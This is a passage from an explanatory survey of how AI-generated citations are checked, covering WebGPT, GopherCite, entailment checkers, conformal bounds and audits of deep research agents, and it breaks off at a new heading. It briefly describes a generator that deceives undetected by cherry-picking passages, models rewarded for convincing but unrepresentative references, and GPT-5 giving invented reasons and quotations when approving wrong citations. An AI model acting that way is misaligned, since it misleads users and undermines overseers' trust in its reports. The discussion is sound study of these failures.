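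Nakano and colleagues required references mainly to help the judges. They argued that judging whether sources support a claim is "much easier" than judging whether an arbitrary claim is accurate. They also argued that unambiguous instructions are easier to write for this task, so judges agree more often. These arguments are close to premises 2 and 3. But they called references "far from a panacea", because their training rewarded the model for choosing references that judges would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. When asked a TruthfulQA question about whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The team also worried that users might trust the answers too much because citations made them look more authoritative.

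DeepMind tested support more directly with GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The model was trained to follow each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google Search, and constrained decoding ensured that the quotation was verbatim. Human raters then judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A reward model trained on such ratings chose among many candidate answers. Like the raters, it received only the quotation as evidence.

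The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a small set of factual questions and 67% of a small set from ELI5. The team then let the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score was low. When it declined about 30% of questions, the figures for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%. This is good evidence that removing weak answers improves what is left, although the system removed whole answers and the team measured support and plausibility, not truth.

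On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. The original model without citations was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it gave more uninformative answers, which the benchmark tends to count as truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

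Menick and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the format. A true answer to the Red Bull question needs a page to quote, and pages denying that the drink makes people grow wings are hard to find. Other true claims also lack a short supporting quotation. Supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher", for example, would take a list of every president's occupations. The team also warned about contentious claims and about cherry-picked evidence, such as a study that other researchers had failed to replicate. They concluded that quoting evidence had to be combined with other tools for building truthful systems.

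WebGPT's judges were told to look for trustworthy references, while GopherCite's developers passed along whatever pages the search returned. This difference may explain some of the gap between their TruthfulQA results, but the systems and the rating procedures also differed in other ways.

### What the conclusion delivers

"The reader can rely on the answer" could be a claim about the text, about the model, or about whether the answer is true. A correct check establishes only a fact about the text, that a passage supports each remaining claim. To conclude that the answer is true, the argument also needs the premise that supported claims are mostly true, which is a claim about the documents.

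A theory of hallucination can define it without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the range of documents from which the training data come. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's errors. Checking citations has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because it compares an answer only with the cited passage.

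The check reveals even less about the model. An honest generator can fail by misreading a passage. A generator that would mislead the user whenever it could do so unnoticed can pass every check by stating only what its passages support, even if it chooses those passages to leave a false impression. Menick and colleagues note that their training encourages agreement between answer and evidence but doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on the evidence. A long record of passed checks is some evidence that a generator usually writes supported text, but not of how it would behave on a task without a checker, such as giving advice from memory.

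This limitation matters a great deal to a developer who hopes to use citation checks to test the model's character, but less to a user who only wants to know whether a sentence about a drug trial matches the trial report.

Checking that a cited source supports a statement also doesn't show whether the statement is harmful. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines an answer's safety as depending on the user's prompt, the answer and a set of written safety rules, with no reference to a cited source. Accurate instructions for making a poison, each with a citation to a chemistry textbook, would pass a support check but should fail a safety check, so a system that needs answers to be both supported and safe has to run both checks.

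### How many false claims reach the reader

The effect of checking on truth depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of passed claims that are in fact unsupported, because the checker missed them. Let f_u be the share of those unsupported claims that are false, and f_s the share of the supported claims that are false. Every passed claim is either supported or unsupported, so

$$\text{share of passed claims that are false} = q f_u + (1-q) f_s$$

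Suppose that 5% of the claims that pass the citation check are unsupported, and that half of those are false. Suppose also that 4% of the supported claims are false because their sources are wrong. Among 1,000 claims that pass, 50 are unsupported, of which 25 are false, and 950 are supported, of which 38 are false. In total, 63 of the 1,000 claims are false, or 6.3%.

The table varies these invented numbers. The first row assumes that a fifth of the generator's claims are unsupported and that nothing removes them.

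| Situation | False and unsupported | False but supported | Total false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check (q = 0.20) | 10.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| With a check (q = 0.05) | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Better check (q = 0.025) | 1.25% | 3.9% | about 5.2% |
| Perfect check (q = 0) | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Original check (q = 0.05), half as many source errors (f_s = 0.02) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

The first check more than halves the number of false claims. Doubling its quality then removes only about one percentage point more, and even a perfect check leaves 4%. With these values, most false claims come from source errors once q falls below about 7.4%. Below that point, developers would probably gain more from improving the documents than the checker. In general, this threshold is q = f_s / (f_u + f_s), so it is lower when the sources are more reliable.

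The table holds f_u at one half throughout, which may be wrong. The unsupported claims a checker misses are probably the ones that most resemble their passages, and these could be false more or less often than the ones it catches. The value of q depends on the generator as well as the checker, since a generator that writes fewer unsupported claims leaves fewer for the checker to miss.

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show how common supported but untruthful answers can be. Raters accepted 59.3% of its answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.4% of all its answers were truthful. So at least 36.9% of all answers were supported and plausible but not truthful, which is at least 62% of the answers raters had accepted. The questions were chosen to cause errors, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

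It is also unclear which term these errors belong to. The Red Bull page is correct about the slogan, and a reader who saw the slogan in context wouldn't conclude that the drink gives anyone wings. Under the previous section's definition of support, the raters were wrong to count the answer as supported, so it belongs with the unsupported claims. A stricter checker could have caught this error, but no check of support would catch a misprint copied from a page.

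### Guarantees without an aligned model

The argument is part of a wider dispute about whether a check outside a model can guarantee anything when nobody has shown that the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. Moon and Varshney hold that it can, for the actions of AI agents. They place a layer of ordinary software between the model and the outside world, and the model can act only by sending this layer commands of fixed types. They prove that the layer enforces its safety policy whatever commands the model sends, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's training or motives. The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

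Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from this guarantee because their policies can't depend on the meaning of natural language. In a citation pipeline, constrained decoding guarantees that a quotation is real, whatever the generator tries to write. But whether the quotation supports the claim depends on meaning, so there is no such proof for the checker's verdict.

The WebGPT and GopherCite teams' warnings count against extending a formal guarantee to the content of answers, though neither team was writing about such guarantees. Nakano and colleagues expected cherry-picking to get worse as models became more capable. Both teams suggested debate as a remedy, in which models also look for evidence against a claim. Debate could expose a one-sided choice of passages, but the result would depend on how well the opposing model searched and argued.

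The remaining support is the checker's measured error rate. Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover, placing results from a finite set of tests lowest, below guarantees for a specified range of inputs and well below proofs that cover every possible action. A checker's error rate comes from a finite set of tests, so it can justify relying on answers that resemble the tested ones, but it is weaker evidence about a generator that has learned to tailor its answers to the checker.

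## How often checkers are wrong, and what can be guaranteed about them

A checker can pass a claim that the passage doesn't support, or flag a claim that it does. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and the keep rate is the share of supported claims that it lets through. Developers need to know both, because a program that flagged every claim would have a perfect catch rate but let no supported claims through. To measure either rate, they need human gold labels, which are people's judgments of whether the passage supports the claim.

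### How a checker reaches its verdict

A small entailment model reads the passage and the claim together and computes a number for each of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. A standard formula turns the three numbers, z₁ to z₃, into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

The support score is the probability of entailment. In an invented example, a model checks the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65 and gives 0.35 to entailment, 0.60 to neutral and 0.05 to contradiction. The system would flag the claim with a threshold of 0.5 and pass it with a threshold of 0.3. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also wrongly flags more supported ones.

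These models learn from labelled examples, and paying people to label real citations is expensive. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore built most of the training data for their checker, AttrScore, from existing datasets. They started with questions paired with an answer and a passage containing it. To create contradictions, they changed the answer or the matching words in the passage. To create examples with too little information, they swapped in a passage that resembled the question but lacked the answer. In one of these, the statement that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side cites an encyclopedia page about the letter thorn. They added data from fact-checking, NLI and summarisation.

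A large language model can do the same job without special training if the developer gives it a rubric, a written list of what to look for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a typical one. The model checks whether the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim appear in the source, whether they match and whether anything contradicts them. It returns 1 or 0 with a written reason, and a fact that the source doesn't mention gets a 0.

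Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that language models filtered claims better when they gave a numerical score than when they answered yes or no. A numerical score also lets the developer change the threshold later. Combining several scores for the same claim also helped, but asking the model to reason step by step or highlight its evidence did not reliably help.

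### Five checkers on the same answers

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five checkers on the same AI answers. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families wrote the answers, each of which drew on several scientific papers. The models worked inside OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems for searching and summarising research, and also from a plain prompt without either. The researchers held the retrieved passages fixed, so the results reflect how the models cited and not how well each system searched.

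The checkers were AttrScore-3B (a version with 3 billion parameters), DeBERTa (a smaller entailment model), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a judge from OpenScholar, and RAGAS (a tool for evaluating RAG answers). AttrScore counted about 3% of citations in the plain-prompt answers as unsupported, the lowest share, while DeBERTa counted between 14% and 18%, the highest. On identical answers, the strictest checker's figure was three to six times the most lenient one's. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the publisher names the checker.

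The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences, using a measure of agreement on flags alone:

$$\text{agreement on flags} = \frac{2 \times \text{citations both checkers flag}}{\text{flags from the first} + \text{flags from the second}}$$

Agreement on which citations to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30 for the three pairs of checkers, while agreement on which to pass was at least 0.90. The counts behind these figures can be worked out from the percentages in the paper. The last column gives the highest agreement each pair could have reached, given how many citations each checker flagged.

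| Pair of checkers | Flags from each | Shared flags | Agreement on flags | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Goo and colleagues conclude that no single checker's flags should be trusted. The strongest evidence for this is the comparison of AttrScore and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of citations but shared only five. AttrScore and DeBERTa differ mostly in strictness, since DeBERTa also flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged. These figures are imprecise because there were so few flags. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50. The 300 sentences also had no human labels, so nobody can say which checker was right.

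### Keep and catch rates on human-labelled pairs

To find out which checkers were right more often, the team tested them on 208 human-labeled pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with evidence. In 71 of the pairs, the evidence did not support the claim. The paper calls the keep rate "recall" and the catch rate "specificity".

Those two rates determine how many unsupported claims remain after a check. If u is the share of unsupported claims before the check, k the keep rate and c the catch rate, the unsupported share of the claims that pass is

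$$q = \frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)k}$$

This is the same q used to calculate the share of false claims that reach the reader. Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. AttrScore passes 90% of the 900 supported claims, or 810, and wrongly passes 46% of the unsupported ones, or 46. So 46 of the 856 claims it passes, or 5.4%, are unsupported. The table gives the same calculation for all five checkers.

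| Checker | Keep rate | Catch rate | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims passed | Unsupported share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 90 | 46 | 5.4% |
| OpenScholar judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 450 | 8 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 486 | 8 | 1.9% |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 630 | 4 | 1.5% |
| DeBERTa | 0.25 | 0.97 | 675 | 3 | 1.3% |

AttrScore reduces the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 5.4%. DeBERTa reduces it to 1.3% but discards three quarters of the supported claims. Switching from AttrScore to DeBERTa would remove 43 more unsupported claims and 585 more supported ones, or about 14 supported claims for each additional unsupported one. If people reviewed the flagged claims instead of deleting them, they would find that 38% of AttrScore's flags were correct, compared with 13% of DeBERTa's.

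Most of the difference between these checkers comes from the score threshold each uses to accept a citation as supported. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen supported pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. It was 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with overlapping confidence intervals. If a developer set all three to the same catch rate, their keep rates would be similar. Goo and colleagues therefore chose AttrScore for their own system because it runs cheaply on one graphics processor. They also consider losing a genuine citation worse than an extra review, although a user mainly worried about hallucination might rank the two errors the other way round.

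AttrScore had two advantages in this test. The team had picked its instructions using the same 208 pairs, and Yue and colleagues list SciFact among the datasets they trained it on. On 802 other SciFact pairs, its keep rate was 0.94 and its catch rate was 0.48, so it missed slightly more than half of the unsupported claims.

DeBERTa's SciFact rates don't apply to the AI answers in the earlier comparison. Unless it does worse than chance, DeBERTa flags unsupported claims at least as often as supported ones. If it had kept only 25% of the supported claims, as it did on SciFact, it would have flagged at least 75% of the 300 sentences, however good their citations were. It flagged 17.7%, so it must have kept at least 82% of the supported claims. One likely reason for the difference is that AI answers stay close to the wording of their passages, which makes support easier to recognise. The 675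 lost claims in the table therefore apply to material like SciFact, and a developer can't assume the same number for a chatbot.

The gold labels also record only whether a source supports a claim. As a control, Goo and colleagues ran AttrScore on 843 items from PubMedQA, where the labels record whether a study's conclusion is yes or no. AttrScore's verdicts agreed with those labels at a rate close to chance (a kappa of 0.02). The team had expected this, because a passage can support a sentence about a study whether the study's conclusion is yes or no.

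### Right topic, wrong passage

Checkers often pass a claim merely because the cited passage is about the same subject. Legal citations make this easy to test, since lawyers usually cite a specific page of a judgment. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Searching a case database can catch invented cases. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, studied the harder problem of real cases that don't support the point a lawyer cites them for.

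Verma took genuine citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered them to be wrong in three ways. The easiest version replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. A harder version used another case cited in the same document, which tends to concern similar law. The hardest version kept the case but changed the page number. Fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, and judged whether the citation was on point.

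They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 36.5% to 60.6% in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in briefs. The table gives results for five of the fourteen on court opinions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a stricter one. The stricter prompt told the model to look for quoted words on the page and to ignore mere similarity of topic. The keep rates are for the original, unspoiled citations.

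| Model | Wrong pages caught | Keep rate | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Keep rate, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 95.9% | 51.5% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 89.0% | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 86.9% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 65.1% | 77.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 56.3% | 82.6% | 35.8% |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt makes models reject more citations overall without making them better at picking out the bad ones. That fits GPT-4o-mini, which gained 23 points on wrong pages and lost 20 on good citations, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 15 points and lost one. The strict prompt looks like a real improvement for the more careful models, though Opus still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

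GPT-4o's results also show that a checker's rates depend heavily on the test conditions. On SciFact, it accepted 46% of supported claims and rejected 92% of unsupported ones. On court opinions, with a different prompt, the figures were 65% and 61%.

In one case that GPT-5 missed, a paragraph quotes a judgment as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The test changed the cited page from 364, the correct one, to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, explaining that the page explicitly makes the point about context and giving a quotation that isn't on the page. About two thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined came with an invented reason like this. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no cause for doubt, so a checker's written reason is poor evidence that it checked the source.

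Many of these errors can be caught without a language model. When a paragraph quoted the judgment and GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search that allowed for small edits to quotations would have caught most of these cases.

Verma's labels aren't perfect, because a wrong page can support the same point by chance, and a model that accepts it is then wrongly scored as making an error. Three legal analysts each judged a sample of 23 citations per dataset, and they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the errors counted against models may therefore be mistaken, but probably not enough to explain catch rates near 40%.

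Shared vocabulary is an equally weak guide to whether evidence supports a scientific claim. Goo and colleagues measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.064 between SciFact claims and supporting evidence, and 0.055 between claims and refuting evidence. A search program that ranks passages by shared words would rank both kinds almost equally. AttrScore did separate them, with average scores of 0.83 for supporting evidence and 0.50 for refuting evidence.

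When the system that Goo and colleagues built flags a claim, it tries to repair the citation. It searches the other passages it retrieved for a better one, using a word-matching program called BM25, and has AttrScore check the new pairing before it moves the citation. In a test on questions about research papers, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. The search seldom helped with the real AI answers, because most of the claims that deserved a flag had no supporting passage anywhere in the material.

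### Passages cut short

A checker can also fail because it never receives the relevant text. Entailment models accept a limited amount of input, often 512 tokens, and a simple way to fit a long passage is to cut off everything past the limit. Goo and colleagues warn that this inflates the share of claims marked unsupported severalfold, since the evidence is often further down. They instead split each passage into overlapping pieces of 600 characters and count a claim as supported if any piece supports it. The model can then find evidence anywhere in the passage, but it still judges each piece alone, so it may reject a claim whose evidence is spread over two distant paragraphs or accept one that a later paragraph retracts.

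The gold labels can have a similar mismatch. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made as a checker. They traced 26.8% to the model having seen only an extract from a web page, when the human annotators had read the whole page before copying the extract out. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable verdicts on the text the model had.

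The opposite mistake is to check a claim against text that isn't the source. Some systems summarize the retrieved documents before the generator reads them, and the summaries may add or distort information. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 944 general-knowledge questions, with summaries about 8% as long as the documents. An entailment model marked 17% of claims as unsupported when it checked them against the summaries, but 88% when it checked them against sentences from the original documents. When the generator read the full documents instead of summaries, 44% of claims were marked as unsupported.

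The 88% figure calls for caution because of how it was measured. For each summary, a program picked the ten source sentences with the most similar wording, and the entailment model kept any that supported the summary by itself. If none did, the claims that relied on the summary counted as unsupported, even if two source sentences together would have supported them. The same model did the matching and the final check, and no person verified its results. The gap is still large enough that a developer who checks against summaries should try checking against the originals.

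### Whether a larger model checks better

Li and colleagues built AttributionBench from seven earlier datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even a GPT-3.5 model with extra training for the task reached only about 80% on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels). GPT-4, with instructions but no extra training, did worse on average. On questions written by specialists, it judged about two thirds of the unsupported claims to be supported when it answered without reasoning first. More than 66% of the errors the team analysed came from overlooking details, such as a number or an event, or from failing to draw an inference that people make easily. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on about 13,000 examples, outperformed GPT-3.5 when GPT-3.5 had only instructions.

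Newer comparisons also show that a model's size and price are poor guides to how well it checks claims. Leung and colleagues tested eight language models on a long AI-written report covering 25 topics. They had planted errors in about 60% of the claims, using 19 methods such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect or linking to the wrong page. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals all overlapped.

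Two judges with similar F1 scores made very different trade-offs between accepting supported claims and catching unsupported ones, which the F1 score alone doesn't show. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and accepted 82% of supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65 and accepted 53%. The paper's figures imply that they caught about 86% and 98% of unsupported claims, respectively. Most of the judges erred on the strict side. They rejected at least 86% of claims with planted errors of every type, but also rejected many good citations.

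The reference labels in this test came largely from language models. Six models proposed a verdict on every citation, and two of them were also among the eight under test. A person then reviewed all the verdicts and settled the 378 on which the six disagreed, but a reviewer who sees six matching verdicts will probably tend to confirm them. Under these labels, only 18.4% of the claims are supported, although the team left about 40% unedited. More than half of the unedited claims must therefore have had either citations that didn't support them or labels that were too strict.

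Chen and colleagues similarly found that a small entailment model, which compared each claim with the whole reference text, did as well as or better than the language models in their tests. They estimate that the language model gpt-oss-20b needs about 30 times as much computation as DeBERTa to process 2,000 tokens. The small entailment model is a sensible starting point, provided the developer tests it on claims like the ones it will check.

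### A bound on the catch rate

Every checker makes mistakes, so a developer might settle for a limit on how many. Goo and colleagues limit the chance that an unsupported citation gets past the checker. They use split-conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold using scores from labelled examples. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had earlier applied conformal prediction to whole answers rather than single citations. Their program deletes GPT-4's least certain claims until everything that remains is correct with a chosen probability. On short biographies, this raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80%.

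The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n claims that people have judged unsupported, and have the checker score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call them s₍₁₎ to s₍ₙ₎.
3. Choose a tolerance α, the share of unsupported claims the developer is willing to miss, and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Set the threshold τ to the k-th score, s₍ₖ₎, and flag every new claim that scores τ or less.

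The proof depends on one assumption, called exchangeability. It requires that a new unsupported claim be no different in kind from the n labelled ones, so that all n + 1 scores are equally likely to fall in any order. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to rank 1st, 2nd or any other place up to (n + 1)th. The system flags the new claim exactly when its score ranks k-th or lower. There are k such places out of n + 1, so

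$$\Pr[s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}] = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge \frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n+1} = 1-\alpha$$

If a new claim's score ties with the threshold, the system flags the claim, which can only raise the catch rate. The proof holds even if the checker is poor. A poor checker gives many unsupported claims high scores, which raises the threshold, so the system also flags more supported claims.

With 25 claims labelled as unsupported and a tolerance of 10%, (25 + 1) × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to k = 24. The threshold is therefore the 24th of the 25 scores in ascending order, or the second highest. The guaranteed catch rate is 24/26, or 92.3%. Goo and colleagues measured an average of 92.2% over 1,000 random splits of real scores. A threshold at the 90% point of the same 25 scores, without the correction for sample size, caught only 84.8%. With 200 labelled claims, the two methods gave almost the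 same result.

Small samples also limit the guarantee a developer can ask for. With eight labelled unsupported claims and the same tolerance, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the system would have to flag everything. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine such claims, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

The promised rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and any particular set can do worse. With 25 independent examples, the true catch rate falls below 90% whenever at least 24 of them happen to score below the point that 90% of all unsupported claims score below. The probability of that is

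$$25 \times 0.9^{24} \times 0.1 + 0.9^{25} \approx 0.27$$

About one developer in four would end up with a threshold that catches less than 90%, without knowing it. More labeled examples make the shortfall smaller. The standard deviation of the true catch rate is about 5 percentage points with 25 examples and 2 with 200.

The bound also doesn't guarantee any particular keep rate, so the developer has to run the checker and count how many citations it flags. Goo and colleagues set their threshold for a 90% catch rate using QASA, a set of questions about research papers. On the AI answers, the checker flagged 2.5% of citations from the plain prompt, 3.3% from OpenScholar and 6.1% from PaperQA2. Flagging a few citations per hundred would be a very small drawback if it caught 90% of the unsupported ones.

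### When the bound doesn't carry over

That low price depended on easy examples. For the unsupported claims in their calibration set, the team had paired answers with other passages from the same paper, and AttrScore gave these pairs an average score of only 0.20. Unsupported SciFact claims, whose evidence is on the same subject but contradicts them, averaged 0.50. Goo and colleagues applied thresholds from the easy set to the 71 harder claims:

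| Intended catch rate | Threshold | Actual catch rate on harder claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 61% |

Out of 100 harder unsupported claims, 63 would get past a threshold that was meant to let 10 through. The proof is still valid, but the harder claims broke its assumption. To catch 90% of them, the team had to raise the threshold to 0.83, which is also the average score of the supported SciFact pairs. At that setting the system flags about 46% of the citations in the AI answers. The remaining limit is how well AttrScore separates supported claims from unsupported ones, which changing the threshold can't improve.

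Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact claims as close to the hardest case and expect real answers to fall between the two sets. That may be optimistic, because a claim that slightly overstates its passage can resemble the passage more closely than a contradicted claim does, and language models often miss overstatement.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in the guarantee for whole answers. When they set the threshold with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers with no claims. Such answers count as correct under this guarantee, so deleting every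 claim would meet the target.

The remedy is to calibrate on the system's own mistakes, using a sample drawn from all its citations, including the ones that passed. The written advice from Goo and colleagues is to label about 200 flagged citations from the target system, but every flagged citation scored at or below the current threshold. A new threshold based only on those would be no higher than the old one, so the unsupported claims that passed before would still pass.

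If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, people have to judge about 4,000 citations to find 200 unsupported ones. A developer who replaces the generator or trains it further may also change the kind of unsupported claims it writes, and would then need a new sample.

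## How well citations support claims in current systems

The value of a check depends partly on how many unsupported claims a system makes, and audits have found many. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had people judge the answers with the "according to" test. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence beside them. YouChat lowered the first average, with only 11.1% of its sentences fully supported, but the other three engines still averaged only 65%. Companies selling legal research tools made stronger promises, such as LexisNexis's "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on more than 200 legal queries and found that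 each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so a long answer with one such error counted as hallucinated.

### Reports by deep research agents

Newer tests cover deep research agents, which are language models that search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues had agents built on 14 models answer 130 research queries from two existing benchmarks. A language model judged each claim against each page it cited.

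Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. More than 80% of the pages cited by the 11 proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were also on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of those models' claims, and 24% to 51% of the claims from the three open models. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
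|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links to see whether they open and look relevant will learn very little about whether the pages support the answer's claims. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 tests, but the pages it cited supported fewer than half of its claims.

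Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more have to combine facts from more pages and so mix them up more often. GPT-5 Mini fits this explanation, since it produced the most cited statements and had the lowest support of the proprietary models. The three open models produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of queries.

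Each model may have answered only some of the 130 queries, which would make small differences between models less reliable. The shares of queries that ended in a properly cited report include 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do.

### How the method could lower the scores

Because the parser applies a closing citation to every uncited sentence before it, a report can score badly even if its citations are accurate. Suppose a paragraph has five sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last two sentences. The parser pairs the citation with each of the five sentences, and two pairs pass, so the paragraph scores 40%. If the parser had paired the citation with only the last sentence, the paragraph would have scored 100%. The other three sentences might be the model's own commentary, or facts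 from its training data that the citation wasn't intended to cover.

The lower score is a reasonable measure of how much of a report is supported by a source. But many readers would take "39% to 77% factual accuracy" to describe how often a model misrepresents the pages it cites, and the score is a less reasonable measure of that.

Cutting source pages short could also have lowered the scores. The relevance judge received at most the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues state this limit only for relevance, so the support judge may have received the whole page. If it received the same shortened text, any claim whose evidence came later would have failed, because the instructions were to give a zero to facts that were absent or uncertain. This would produce high relevance and low support, since the opening of a page usually shows its topic but often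 not the particular figure a report cites.

The team calibrated the judge of support by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but does not report how often the judge was wrong. That matters because a measured 48% could mean that about 50% of claims are really supported if the judge had the error rates of one judge that Leung and colleagues tested, or about 90% if it had those of another.

### More searching, less support

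Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make before writing. The table gives the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
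| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still found suitable pages but had more trouble matching facts to their sources as the number of pages grew.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. An agent that has searched 150 times will probably write a longer report with more detailed claims than one that has searched twice, and detailed claims are harder to support. Longer reports may also have more uncited sentences for each citation. In that case the parser's rule would cause some of the fall, and relevance would stay high because the extra sentences are about the same subject.

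The paper gives no sample sizes, and some samples could be small: 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be four out of five. Even so, GPT-5.4's fall is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between Opus's first and last scores is weaker evidence by itself, but its scores fell almost steadily across all seven settings. Developers who offer a "more thorough" research mode should at least test whether its citations get worse.

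### Hard questions over several turns

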